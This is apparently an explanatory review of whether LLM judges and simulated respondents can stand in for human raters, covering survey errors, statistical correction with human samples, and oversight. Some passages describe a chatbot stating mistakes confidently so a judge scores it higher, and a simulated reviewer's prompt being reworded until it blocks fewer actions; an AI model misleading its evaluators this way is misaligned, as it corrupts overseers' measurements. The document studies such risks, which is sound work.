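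GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones would probably notice the mosquito. But the team found similar discrepancies in Centaur, a model trained on millions of human choices. Schröder and colleagues think the problem is general. Because a model learns from text, they expect it to give humanlike answers when the wording resembles its training data, but not necessarily when familiar words have a new meaning. Researchers run experiments mainly to learn about untested situations, where this weakness would do the most harm.

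The paper also cites a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that no feasible procedure can learn, from observations alone, to respond as people do to every possible input. The proof rules out a perfect substitute for a person, but it is less of a problem for a developer who wants a substitute rater for customer-service chats, since the rater only has to match people on those chats.

In the philosophy of science, "surrogative reasoning" means learning about one thing by studying another. *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025) gives the example of a scale model of a bridge, which represents the bridge because it resembles it in the relevant features. Anyone who uses a language model to learn about people must likewise justify the link between the model and people, which is difficult because nobody can follow all the steps the model takes to reach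 an answer.

Reliabilists respond that a good enough record justifies trusting a process that nobody understands. Critics reply that a flawed process can also give correct results, so researchers must also examine how the model works, for example by comparing its internal activity with brain recordings. Medicine supports both sides. Fialuridine caused liver failure in patients despite a good safety record in animals, but doctors also thought they understood how the arrhythmia drugs worked until CAST showed they were wrong. A good record is probably enough while new cases resemble the old ones. When they don't, researchers need some understanding of the process to judge whether the record still applies.

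### Six fallacies

*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, an article in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, lists six mistakes in the case for replacement. The explanations and examples below apply them to simulated raters and respondents.

1. *Equating token prediction with human intelligence.* A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Doing this well does not show that it thinks as people do.
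2. *Treating the model as the average human.* The people who wrote its training text are not a random sample of humanity, so its usual answer may not be the usual human answer.
3. *Interpreting alignment as explanation.* Centaur predicted people's choices well even when it had only their past choices to go on, so its success did not explain how they made them.
4. *Anthropomorphising AI systems.* A judge that writes "I found this argument moving" has not necessarily been moved.
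5. *Essentialising identities.* A prompt to answer "as a Muslim woman" invites the model to treat millions of people as having one opinion.
6. *Substituting model data for human evidence.* A researcher who has only simulated answers reports them as a finding about people.

The article distinguishes technical limits, which better engineering could remove, from conceptual ones, which come from differences between statistical and biological intelligence. Supporters of replacement can concede several of these points, because a developer who only wants accurate predictions does not need to believe that the model thinks or feels. But if the model essentialises identities, its predictions should also be wrong, because simulated members of a group would be too alike.

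### Errors in simulated surveys

In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center tested whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. According to another chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, the simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal.

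A simulation could make both errors by giving each person the most common answer in their group. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans supported a policy, the simulation would report support of 100% among Democrats and 0% among Republicans, turning a 20-point gap into a 100-point one. If the parties were the same size, overall support would still be 50%, so anyone who checked only the total would find nothing wrong. On another question, 60% of one party and 70% of the other might agree, and the simulation would report that everyone does. Real simulations are less extreme than this example.

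False unanimity would also distort a reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% preference for one answer implies a score gap of about 0.4, and a 95% preference implies about 2.9. If 60% of people prefer the more cheerful answer but 95% of simulated raters do, the reward model's score gap between the answers will be about seven times as large as it should be.

Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that simulations were substantially less accurate for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. This counts against the hope of some supporters that simulations could supply the views of groups that are hard to reach. Developers would also find these errors hard to detect, because they have few real answers from such groups to check against.

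Simulated answers can also misrepresent how one opinion or trait relates to another. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (Porter, 2026) describes a comparison with the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Of the relationships estimated from simulated answers, 48% differed significantly from those in the human data. Nearly a third of these, or about 15% of all the relationships, pointed in the opposite direction.

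Accuracy on familiar questions may be a poor guide to accuracy on new ones. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report four experiments for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, which pollsters ask about constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, it was wrong by as much as 12.8 points. One likely reason is that the model had seen many published polls on Trump's approval and few or none on the other questions.

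Verasight's team also increased the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, and the error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. Nearly all of the error was bias, because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size and would have fallen to about 2.2 points.

Predicting individuals is harder still. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) notes that digital twins might one day negotiate, work or date on behalf of the people they imitate. They would need to be much more accurate first. *Digital twins, synthetic data, and how to not fool yourself*, an account of Columbia University work by the research firm PSB Insights, puts the average correlation between a twin's answers and its human counterpart's below 0.20. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation between people, and inconsistency in people's own answers is unlikely to explain such a low figure.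 The twins did preserve general patterns across the population, and PSB recommends them for quickly exploring many options before a real study. Gupta's *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (*Science News*, 2026) likewise reports that digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the individuals they imitate.

### Reliable but not valid

Getting the same results each time is not enough reason for a developer to trust a simulated survey. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a summary from the research centre CRC TRR 190, describes a study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr that shows why. They repeated a survey about plant-based alternatives to meat in three weekly waves, collecting three samples of real people and generating 21 simulated samples with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, for a total of 11,648 observations on 123 variables.

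The team compared three ways of producing simulated respondents. Samples generated as a whole batch from a single prompt passed tests of consistency across the waves at an average rate of 0.59. Generating respondents one after another raised the rate to 0.75. The best method, which created a varied set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, reached 0.86, close to the human samples' 0.87.

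The best simulated samples were about as reliable as people by this measure. But their average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all conditions, and the better methods improved agreement much less than consistency. The survey covered only one subject, so the exact figures may not apply to other uses. Still, a developer who reruns an LLM judge and gets the same verdicts has learned only that the judge is reliable. Similarly, the ALS re-tests made the mouse results more reliable but did not make the mouse a valid model.

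Even this reliability may depend on keeping the prompt unchanged. Kennedy, Shor and Austin found that reordering the facts they gave a model about each respondent, without changing the wording, could change estimates of overall public opinion by ten points or more.

### A prediction of approval is not approval

Porter's main objection would remain even if the simulations were accurate. If a campaign manager asks a model what undecided voters thought of a debate, the answer may be correct, but no voter gave it. Pew Research Center follows the same principle by having only real people answer its surveys, as Deane (2026) explains in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*. In a separate interview on the future of polling, the center accepts that AI may eventually imitate people's answers more accurately, but maintains that asking real people is a core purpose of polling.

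The difference between predicting a person's answer and asking for it matters more in oversight than in a poll, because approval gives permission as well as information about what someone wants. A bank that could predict almost perfectly which customers would accept a loan still couldn't lend to them until they agreed. Similarly, if a model correctly predicts that a user would let an agent sell her car, the agent still needs her permission to sell it.

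A simulated reviewer can reject an action, but the developer decides how much its objections count. If it blocks too many actions, the developer can reword the prompt until it blocks fewer. This could happen without bad intent, since changing the order of the facts may be enough to change the verdict. A human reviewer can complain to a regulator or refuse to change her mind, and others can hold her responsible if she approves something harmful.

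Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to design them so that natural persons can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and to stop the system. In law, a natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company, so a simulated human could not fill this role, however accurate it was.

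Under the Act as first passed, this requirement would apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 covers human oversight of a system in use and does not require people to supply the preference labels in training. The overseers may use AI tools, as long as they can overrule the system themselves.

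### How supporters can reply

Many labelling jobs involve no authority. A rater who marks which of two summaries gets a date wrong is not authorizing anything, and she does not control how the company uses her label. Replacing her with a simulated rater might make the labels less accurate, but it would not take any authority away from her. The argument from authority is much stronger when an agent wants to spend a user's money, or when labels determine how a chatbot answers questions that divide the public. Even on divisive questions, the public did not choose the paid raters who now supply the labels.

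Human approval can also involve little judgment, as when someone clicks "allow" on every request. To guard against this, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A good simulated reviewer might catch more dangerous actions than a tired person, which is a reason to show the person the simulation's warnings and perhaps to let the simulation block actions by itself. But a prediction that the person would approve an action is not their permission to take it.

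Some errors look correctable. Porter mentions a 2025 study of public opinion in Chile in which simulated answers matched real ones very well on some measures of trust, though accuracy varied substantially between questions and groups. Park's simulations improved with more information about each person. But newer models, combinations of models and live news did not help in Verasight's experiments, and some made the answers worse. Reducing one type of error may also leave others unchanged, as Jahn and colleagues found with consistency and agreement.

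Supporters can also question the human data that simulations are judged against. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, doubts that simulated people are accurate but asks which answer to trust when a simulation disagrees with an online panel. Pollsters can't survey truly random samples, and many people refuse to respond, so pollsters already use statistical models to adjust the answers they get.

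Elections provide a firmer standard because officials count the votes. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared predictions in 14 races. The simulated surveys missed the margin between the two parties by a typical 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls from the same day. The difference is modest, though, 14 races is a small sample, and Verasight has the same commercial interest.

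Recht argues that much of the disagreement is about whether a poll is a forecast or a measurement. A forecaster doesn't have to talk to voters, because the election will show whether the forecast was right. A pollster measuring what people think today has no later vote count to check the result against, and Recht finds that academic disputes over simulated respondents are mostly about this second use. A prediction of which answer a rater will choose is a forecast that developers can check by asking the rater. They can't check the conclusion of one of Leike's simulated discussions that way.

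Schröder and colleagues repeat an objection by Harding and colleagues that even a simulation that is almost always right needs validation against human data, and researchers who have that data could use it without the simulation. This objection is strong if validation takes as many people as the original study would have, but weaker if a small human sample can reveal the simulation's errors well enough to correct a much larger set of simulated answers.

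## The case for correcting simulated judgments with a human sample

Hullman and colleagues would let researchers explore with simulations alone, but would require a human sample and this kind of explicit correction before anyone treats a result as established.

### Exploring and confirming

Suppose a developer has 50 ideas for making a chatbot's refusals less irritating but can test only three on people. Simulated users can help choose the three. If they matched people in a similar study, there is good reason to use them here, because a bad choice only wastes a test. Hullman and colleagues cite work by Manning and colleagues in which simulations predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, missing two of the smaller ones. That is good enough for a shortlist, but researchers should expect some false leads because many of the effects they look for are small.

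Confirming a result is harder, because agreement between simulated and human answers in one study does not rule out errors that matter in the next. Ludwig and colleagues, whose analysis Hullman's team adopts, give two conditions for using simulated answers as if they were human. The model must not have seen the test material in training, and its errors must not change the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. The second condition is hard to meet because errors can average to zero and still distort a comparison. Suppose an LLM judge scores long answers 2 points too high and short ones 2 points too low. If both are equally common, its average error is zero. But if one chatbot writes only long answers and another only short ones, the comparison will be off by 4 points in favour of the first.

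Egami and colleagues simulated a similar problem with labels that were 90% accurate. A regression on those labels was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A researcher could look for such errors on a new task by comparing the model with people, but that requires human data from that task.

### Measuring the judge's error

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known way to use such data. For a simple average, its formula is the difference estimator, which survey statisticians have long known.

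Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer a new chatbot's answers to the old one's. Let Y be a person's verdict on a comparison, 1 for the new chatbot and 0 for the old one, and let f be the LLM judge's verdict on the same comparison. Whatever the judge's faults,

average of Y = average of f + average of (Y − f)

because the two averages of f cancel out. The average of f is cheap to estimate from a large set of N comparisons that only the judge has assessed. The average of Y − f, the gap between people and the judge, requires human verdicts, but a small set of n comparisons may be enough. Adding the two gives the corrected result:

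estimate = (average of f over the N comparisons) + (average of Y − f over the n comparisons)

In an invented example, the judge prefers the new chatbot in 70% of 10,000 comparisons. People and the judge both assess another 500 comparisons from the same source, and the judge prefers the new chatbot in 68% of them and people in 58%. The human figure is 10 points lower, so the corrected estimate is 70% minus 10 points, or 60%.

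The two sets are independent, so the variance of the estimate is the sum of the variances of its parts:

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side. Suppose that in 15% of the 500 comparisons only the judge favours the new chatbot, and in 5% only the people do. Var(Y − f) is then 0.19, and the results are:

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
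|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 comparisons | 70% | 69.1% to 70.9% |
| People alone, 500 comparisons | 58% | 53.7% to 62.3% |
| Judge corrected with people | 60% | 56.1% to 63.9% |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval almost certainly misses the true value. The correction removes the bias, but the result is only a little more precise than the human sample alone, as if there were about 600 human labels instead of 500.

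This calculation needs no assumption about how the judge reaches its verdicts, but it does assume that the people assessed a random sample of the comparisons the developer cares about and that nobody trained the judge on those comparisons.

### How much the simulated verdicts add

The gain depends on the correlation, ρ, between people's verdicts and the judge's. If both have the same variance, σ², then Var(Y − f) = 2σ²(1 − ρ). When N is so large that Var(f)/N is negligible, the corrected estimate has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, compared with σ²/n for the human sample alone. The correction is therefore equivalent to multiplying the number of human labels by 1/(2(1 − ρ)). This factor is about 1.7 at a correlation of 0.7. It is 1 at 0.5, so the judge adds nothing, and below 0.5 the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

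A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this loss by giving the judge's verdicts a weight, λ:

estimate = (average of Y over n) + λ × (average of f over N − average of f over n)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. In the example, the judge preferred the new chatbot in 68% of the small set and 70% of the large one, which suggests that the small set was slightly unfavourable to the new chatbot. With λ = 1, the formula therefore raises the human figure from 58% to 60%. When the variances are equal and N is very large, the best λ is ρ, and the variance falls to σ²(1 − ρ²)/n. The table shows how many human labels used alone would give the same precision as one human label combined with the judge's labels in this way.

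| Correlation between people and judge | Full weight | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a rule for planning a study. Using the judge reduces the number of human labels required by a proportion of about ρ², so a correlation of 0.7 cuts the number by about half, and 0.9 cuts it by about four fifths.

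Nobody knows the best weight in advance, so developers have to estimate it from the same few human labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that errors in this estimate can cancel out the benefit. For normally distributed data, the correlation must exceed 1/√(n − 2) before the method beats human labels alone. This threshold is 0.2 for 27 labels and 0.1 for 102, so the method would fail only with a very poor judge or a very small sample. Using the same labels to set the weight and to produce the estimate can also make the confidence interval too narrow. Splitting the labels between the two tasks fixes this but raises the threshold.

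In studies of human behaviour, the gains have been small so far. Hullman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combination was worth at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35. Krsteski and colleagues gained up to 14% on two large social surveys. Better models may improve on this, but people's own inconsistency limits how large the gains can be.

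In a comment under her blog post *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman suggests that the gains can be larger when models label texts, because human annotators usually disagree less than survey respondents do. Preference labels probably fall in between, since raters follow shared instructions but still often disagree.

Harding objects that researchers with human data could do without the simulation. How well the method answers this objection also depends on the size of the gain. A 13% gain hardly justifies the extra complexity, but a developer who pays experts by the hour would be glad to halve the number of labels.

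### The limit when the judge is weaker than the model

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation pipelines treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on rules of thumb, such as asking the judge several times. Leaving the verdicts uncorrected is especially risky when the model is better than the judge. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, and that the models under test get everything right that the judge does. Any further question a better model gets right is one the judge gets wrong, so the judge would mark the better model's correct answer as a mistake and rank the models in exactly the reverse order.

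*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) uses this example to show why correction is necessary, then proves a limit on how much human labelling it can save. The proof covers verdicts with two values, such as right or wrong. If the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the model's answers, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. An unbiased method can then at most halve the number of human labels needed for the same precision, however many simulated verdicts the developer adds.

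In a hypothetical case, a model gets 90 out of 100 answers right, and the judge makes ten mistakes in assessing them. At best, the judge catches all ten wrong answers and mistakenly rejects ten right ones. Its verdicts are correct 90% of the time, yet half of its rejections are false alarms. ρ² is 0.44, so the human labels count as 1.8 times as many. A judge that approved every answer would also be correct 90% of the time but would add no information.

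Dorner and colleagues then measured the possible gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, the set of chatbot comparisons that Zheng and colleagues used. With ordinary right-or-wrong verdicts, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one, and was often far lower. The judges they tested are now old, but the proof applies to any judge.

The proof does not cover a chatbot that wins only half of its comparisons, because most judges agree with people more than half the time. The gain may still be modest. If a judge agrees with people 85% of the time and its errors fall evenly on both chatbots, the correlation between its labels and theirs is 0.7, so the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from just under twice as many human labels alone.

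A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates can save more human labels. If it makes half as many mistakes, the maximum reduction rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Such a judge might exist when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a leading model judges a small, cheap one. But for a developer's strongest new model, a better judge may not exist. The limit also applies to human proxies. If experts set the standard and crowdworkers are right less often than the model, the crowdworkers' labels can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

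### Choosing which comparisons people see

Developers can also save human effort by sending people only some of the comparisons and leaving the rest to a model. They can send people the comparisons on which the model's judgments are least certain, which is simpler than using Miranda and colleagues' trained program. Zrnic and Candès develop this idea in *Active Statistical Inference* (2024).

Choosing comparisons this way will bias the correction unless the developer accounts for it. Suppose the judge is confident about 8,000 of the 10,000 comparisons and unsure about 2,000. People label a random 160 of the confident ones (2%) and 340 of the unsure ones (17%). They prefer the new chatbot less often than the judge does, by 4 percentage points on the confident comparisons and 34 on the unsure ones. A simple average over the 500 labels gives a gap of 24 points and a corrected estimate of 46%,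 which would make the new chatbot look worse than the old one.

The right calculation weights each label by one divided by its chance of selection, so a label from the confident group counts 50 times and one from the unsure group about six times. The gap becomes 10 points (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 34), and the estimate is 60%. Egami and colleagues' version of the correction, which Hullman and colleagues describe, weights labels this way and requires the developer to know every comparison's chance of selection.

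If some comparisons have no chance of being shown to people, no weighting can make up for it. A developer who never shows people the comparisons on which the judge is confident will not discover when it is confident but wrong, just as a drug company seldom discovers that it discarded a good drug. People therefore need to see at least a small random share of all comparisons. Dorner and colleagues point out that letting the judge abstain when it is unsure can also bias a comparison between two models, because it may abstain more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

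### Applying an old correction to something new

So far, the correction has required human labels for each new chatbot. It would be cheaper to learn the judge's errors once, from past experiments, and apply the same correction to later ones. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), Spotify researchers Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren examined when this works. Spotify, like many online companies, relies on A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare what the users do.

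The team used old A/B tests from Upworthy, a website that tried out several headlines for each article. They picked 417 tests in which only one of the two headlines was a question, and had GPT-4o mini predict how often readers would click on each. They averaged ten predictions per headline to reduce random variation. They then fitted statistical models to estimate actual click rates from the predicted ones, and tested the models on headlines not used in the fitting.

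| | Effect of a question on the click rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Real readers | −0.116 |
| Uncorrected predictions | −0.045 |
| Corrected with a straight line | −0.056 |
| Corrected with gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 |
| Corrected with a random forest | −0.079 |

The uncorrected predictions recovered only 39% of the real effect. The better of the two more flexible corrections (the trees and the forest) recovered only about two thirds. Persson and colleagues conclude that both corrections close the gap, because the remaining difference could be due to chance, but 417 tests are too few to show whether the shortfall is real.

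The correction is valid under two conditions. *Surrogacy* requires the model's prediction, together with background facts such as headline length, to capture the treatment's whole effect on readers. This is Prentice's fourth criterion, with the prediction as the surrogate. *Comparability* requires the relation between predictions and behaviour to be the same in the new experiment as in the old ones. Developers can test surrogacy on past treatments, and a failure is a good reason to reject the correction. The straight line failed such a test. But passing the test does not show that the conditions hold for an untried treatment.

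The team's simulated data don't illustrate this very convincingly. The correction missed an effect of 0.30 by 0.12 for a familiar treatment and an effect of 0.72 by 0.14 for a new one, so its relative error was smaller for the new treatment. Torcetrapib is a better illustration, because no correction learned from earlier cholesterol drugs would have accounted for its effect on blood pressure.

Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, adds that headlines are close to an ideal case. The outcome is a single click, the treatments are all short texts, and language models are trained on a lot of text about what makes people click. Changes to a product's layout or price would be harder to predict. Companies also update their models, so a correction can become outdated even if people's behavior doesn't change. Developers would have to keep collecting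 human data for as long as they use the correction.

For an AI developer, the new treatment might be a different training method. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) examines whether a judge's scores predict the effect of such a change in language models, a question of intervention-level validity. A correction learned from last year's chatbots could fail on a new one that states its mistakes more persuasively. It is safer to show people a sample of the new chatbot's answers and recalculate the correction. Persson and colleagues likewise favour a small human pilot study, which should be larger when the treatment is less familiar or a wrong decision would do more harm. This reduces the savings, but it answers critics who doubt that past agreement will carry over, because the correction no longer depends on past agreement.

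### Errors that the human sample shares or misses

The method moves the judge's average towards people's, so it can't remove an error that both make. Suppose an assertive tone misleads an LLM judge as it misled the people Hosking and colleagues studied. Both the judge and the human raters approve 80% of a chatbot's answers, but only 65% are accurate. The gap between the judge and the raters is zero, so the corrected estimate is still 80%. More labels of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. The developer needs a better standard, such as the judgments of experts who have time to check the facts.

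The people in the sample may also differ from those the developer cares about. Hullman and colleagues note that social scientists often have to rely on students or online volunteers. If researchers know how the volunteers differ from the public, they can give more weight to answers from under-represented groups. A method by Guerdan and colleagues does this and stays valid if either the weights or the model of people's answers is right. But weighting can't supply the answers of a group that is missing from the sample, such as Black Republicans.

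Correcting an average does not correct the individual verdicts. A developer may know that the judge favours the new chatbot 10 points too often without knowing which verdicts are wrong. That is enough to evaluate the chatbot, but not to decide whether an agent may delete a particular file. Correction is also harder to apply to training. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to logistic regression, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, so it could correct a very simple reward model. But their main guarantee covers only convex problems, in which any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall, and training a large neural network is not convex.

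Rare errors are especially easy to miss. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is dangerous and the judge approves it. A random sample of 500 human labels has a 95% chance of containing no such answer, in which case the correction makes no allowance for it. The estimate is still statistically unbiased, because its errors would average out over many samples, but the developer has only one. People would have to search deliberately for such answers to find them.

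## Does agreement with people show that a proxy will judge changes correctly?

Supporters of replacement usually validate an LLM judge by counting how often it agrees with people about individual answers. But developers mostly want to know whether a change, such as a new prompt or training method, has improved their system. If agreement on answers guaranteed correct verdicts on changes, a developer could validate a judge once and then stop asking people. Otherwise, the developer needs either a record of how well the judge predicted the effects of past changes or new human labels for each change.

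In October 2026, Mårten Schultzberg of Spotify set out the problem in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, whose running example is a company with an AI agent for customer support. An LLM judge reads a sample of the agent's replies and decides whether each one resolves the customer's problem correctly. The company cares about a slightly different outcome, whether the problem stays solved for a week without the customer writing again or needing a member of staff. When the company changes the agent, it can adopt the change because the judge's score rose, reject it because the score fell, or run an A/B test on real customers.

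### Four levels of validity

Schultzberg separates four claims that people may have in mind when they call an evaluation valid:

| Level | Claim | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The judge gives the same verdict on an answer as people do | Agreement on a sample of answers |
| Cross-system | The evaluation ranks different models as people do | Benchmark scores compared with people's preferences |
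| Unit | Within one experiment, the change affects users only through what the score measures | Score and outcome recorded for the same users |
| Trial | Changes that raise the score more also help users more | Past changes with both effects measured |

Developers usually have evidence for the first two claims. The unit-level claim is Prentice's criterion, which is hard even to check here because the judge's scores are for answers, while the outcomes are for customers. A company deciding whether to adopt a change needs the trial-level claim to hold, which is the same intervention-level validity that a surrogate endpoint needs.

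The unit-level claim can hold even when the trial-level claim fails completely. Suppose the judge scores how detailed the replies are, and every change affects customers only by altering the amount of detail. Prentice's criterion then holds in every experiment. But extra detail might help customers in half of the experiments and confuse them in the other half, so knowing that a new change adds detail would not help the company predict whether customers will benefit. The reverse can also happen. A score may reflect each customer's experience too noisily to satisfy Prentice's criterion, while its average still rises by exactly as much as the outcome in every experiment.

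### A score that rises while quality falls

High agreement does not even guarantee that the score moves in the right direction. Suppose that 60% of a chatbot's answers are good before a change and 58% after it. The judge passes 90% of good answers throughout. It passes 10% of bad answers before the change and 30% afterwards, perhaps because the new version states its mistakes more confidently. For 1,000 answers from each version, the results are:

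| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 600 | 580 |
| Good answers that the judge passes | 540 | 522 |
| Bad answers | 400 | 420 |
| Bad answers that the judge passes | 40 | 126 |
| Judge's score | 58% | 65% |

The developer sees a gain of seven points, although quality has fallen by two. The judge is still right about 90% of the old version's answers and 82% of the new version's, or 86% overall. GPT-4 agreed with people at about the same rate in the study by Zheng and colleagues.

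A judge's errors can reverse the measured effect when its error rate changes along with the system. If the judge had passed 10% of bad answers both times, its score would have fallen from 58% to 56.4%. A constant error rate shrinks the measured effect, here to 80% of its true size, but preserves its direction as long as the judge is better than chance.

A small shift in the judge's accuracy can make the score fall while quality rises. In one of Schultzberg's examples, quality rises from 63% to 65%, but the judge becomes three percentage points less likely to recognise a good answer, and the score falls by a quarter of a point. Language models tend to favour text written by the same model, which is one known cause of such shifts. A developer who replaces a chatbot's underlying model with the one that also does the judging could therefore see a higher score without better answers.

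People can expose the problem by labelling a sample of answers from both versions. Once the developer knows how often the judge passes good and bad answers, simple arithmetic recovers the true quality:

quality = (score − pass rate for bad answers) / (pass rate for good answers − pass rate for bad answers)

For the new version this gives (0.648 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 58%. If the developer had human labels only from the old version and assumed that the judge still passed 10% of bad answers, the formula would give 69%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected score. This supports collecting a new human sample for each new system.

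### How noise hides a useful judge

The same kind of evidence can also make a judge look worse than it is. To measure trial-level validity, a company needs past changes for which it has both the judge's result and an A/B test result. Each result comes from a limited sample, so some of the variation in results between changes is noise.

In the customer-support example, the true effects on the judge's score have a variance of 4, and measurement adds another 1, so 80% of the observed variation is real. The true effects on customers have a variance of 0.09, and the A/B tests add as much again in noise, so 50% of that variation is real. If the true R² between the two kinds of effect is 0.6, the company will observe about

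0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

and may discard a judge that predicts fairly well. The remedy is to subtract the known noise from both variances before calculating R². In Schultzberg's simulations, this removed most of the bias with 200 past changes, although a single estimate was still often wrong by 0.1 or more. Few teams will have 200 comparable changes to learn from.

Even if the true R² were 0.6, the judge's scores would settle only a minority of decisions. Suppose the company accepts at most a 10% chance that a change it adopts without a trial fails to help customers, and the same chance that one it rejects would have helped. It could then adopt a change if the judge's score rose by at least 2.9 points and reject it if the score fell by at least 3.0. About 14% of changes would meet the threshold for adoption and 6% would meet the threshold for rejection, leaving 80% for A/B tests. Avoiding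 a fifth of the trials may still be worth a lot to a busy company.

### Two tests on real changes

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline changes from the Upworthy archive. GPT-4o mini rated each headline from 0 to 100 for how clearly it told readers what they would get, without holding back the point to force a click. Both the ratings and the click rates were fairly precise, and after correction for the remaining noise, the R² between them was 0.023. The rule would have adopted a headline without an A/B test only if its rating rose by at least 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so every headline was sent to a test.

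This result shows that a precise measurement of one quality can be almost useless for predicting another that sounds related. A headline that explains the article clearly may even give readers less reason to open it. The result does not show that language models are bad at predicting clicks, because the model had rated something else. When Persson and colleagues asked the same model to predict clicks from Upworthy headlines, its predictions recovered part of the effect. The 183 changes were also of ten kinds, with 9 to 27 of each, too few to rule out a useful relation for some kinds.

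Using a larger set of results from Meta, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, compared a classifier's predictions with A/B test results for 489 pairs of chatbot versions from 27 experiments. The classifier was a language model trained on past conversations to predict whether a user would come back within six hours. It scored each version's answers to a fixed set of 4,832 cases, and the A/B tests then measured how much people used the chatbot over seven days.

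In one batch of five experiments, the classifier made a confident prediction for each of the 22 comparisons between models from different capability tiers, and all 22 predictions were in the wrong direction. In the next batch, of eight experiments, it made 31 more predictions in the wrong direction. A merely noisy judge would have been right about half the time. Moving between tiers seems to have affected the score and the users in opposite ways.

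Using earlier experiments, the team had also fitted a formula that combined the classifier's score with a few other facts about each change, including whether it moved to a higher or lower tier. They fixed the formula before either batch. In the second batch it made 75 confident predictions, of which 58 were right and none was in the wrong direction. The other 17 concerned changes whose effect was too small or uncertain for the A/B test to detect. On a separate set of 157 comparisons, Li and colleagues also tried five other evaluators the company used, some of them model-based judges and the rest rule-based checks. None was right in more than about 45% of its confident predictions, compared with 73% for the calibrated classifier.

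This is good evidence that a proxy can predict the effects of changes once developers have calibrated it on past changes. It is weaker evidence for the classifier itself, because most of the improvement came from knowing the tier. Among comparisons within a tier, the formula made 25 correct predictions and the classifier alone made 23. The predictions were also about how much people use the chatbot, which is easier to measure than whether it helps them. More use doesn't always mean more help, since someone may return within six hours because the first answer was wrong.

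### Debate with human and model judges

Research on AI oversight has nothing like Meta's collection of trials, but Carro and colleagues' comparison of human and model judges directly tests one change, the addition of a debate. Each question paired a true claim about a scientific or technological development with a false one. For example, one claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded research into them and then lost interest. The judge picked a claim, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each to defend opposite claims, and picked again.

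| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant, but the loss for Claude Sonnet 4 was not (p = 0.068). The human figures are also less certain than they look, because the 507 participants were split among five conditions, about a hundred in each.

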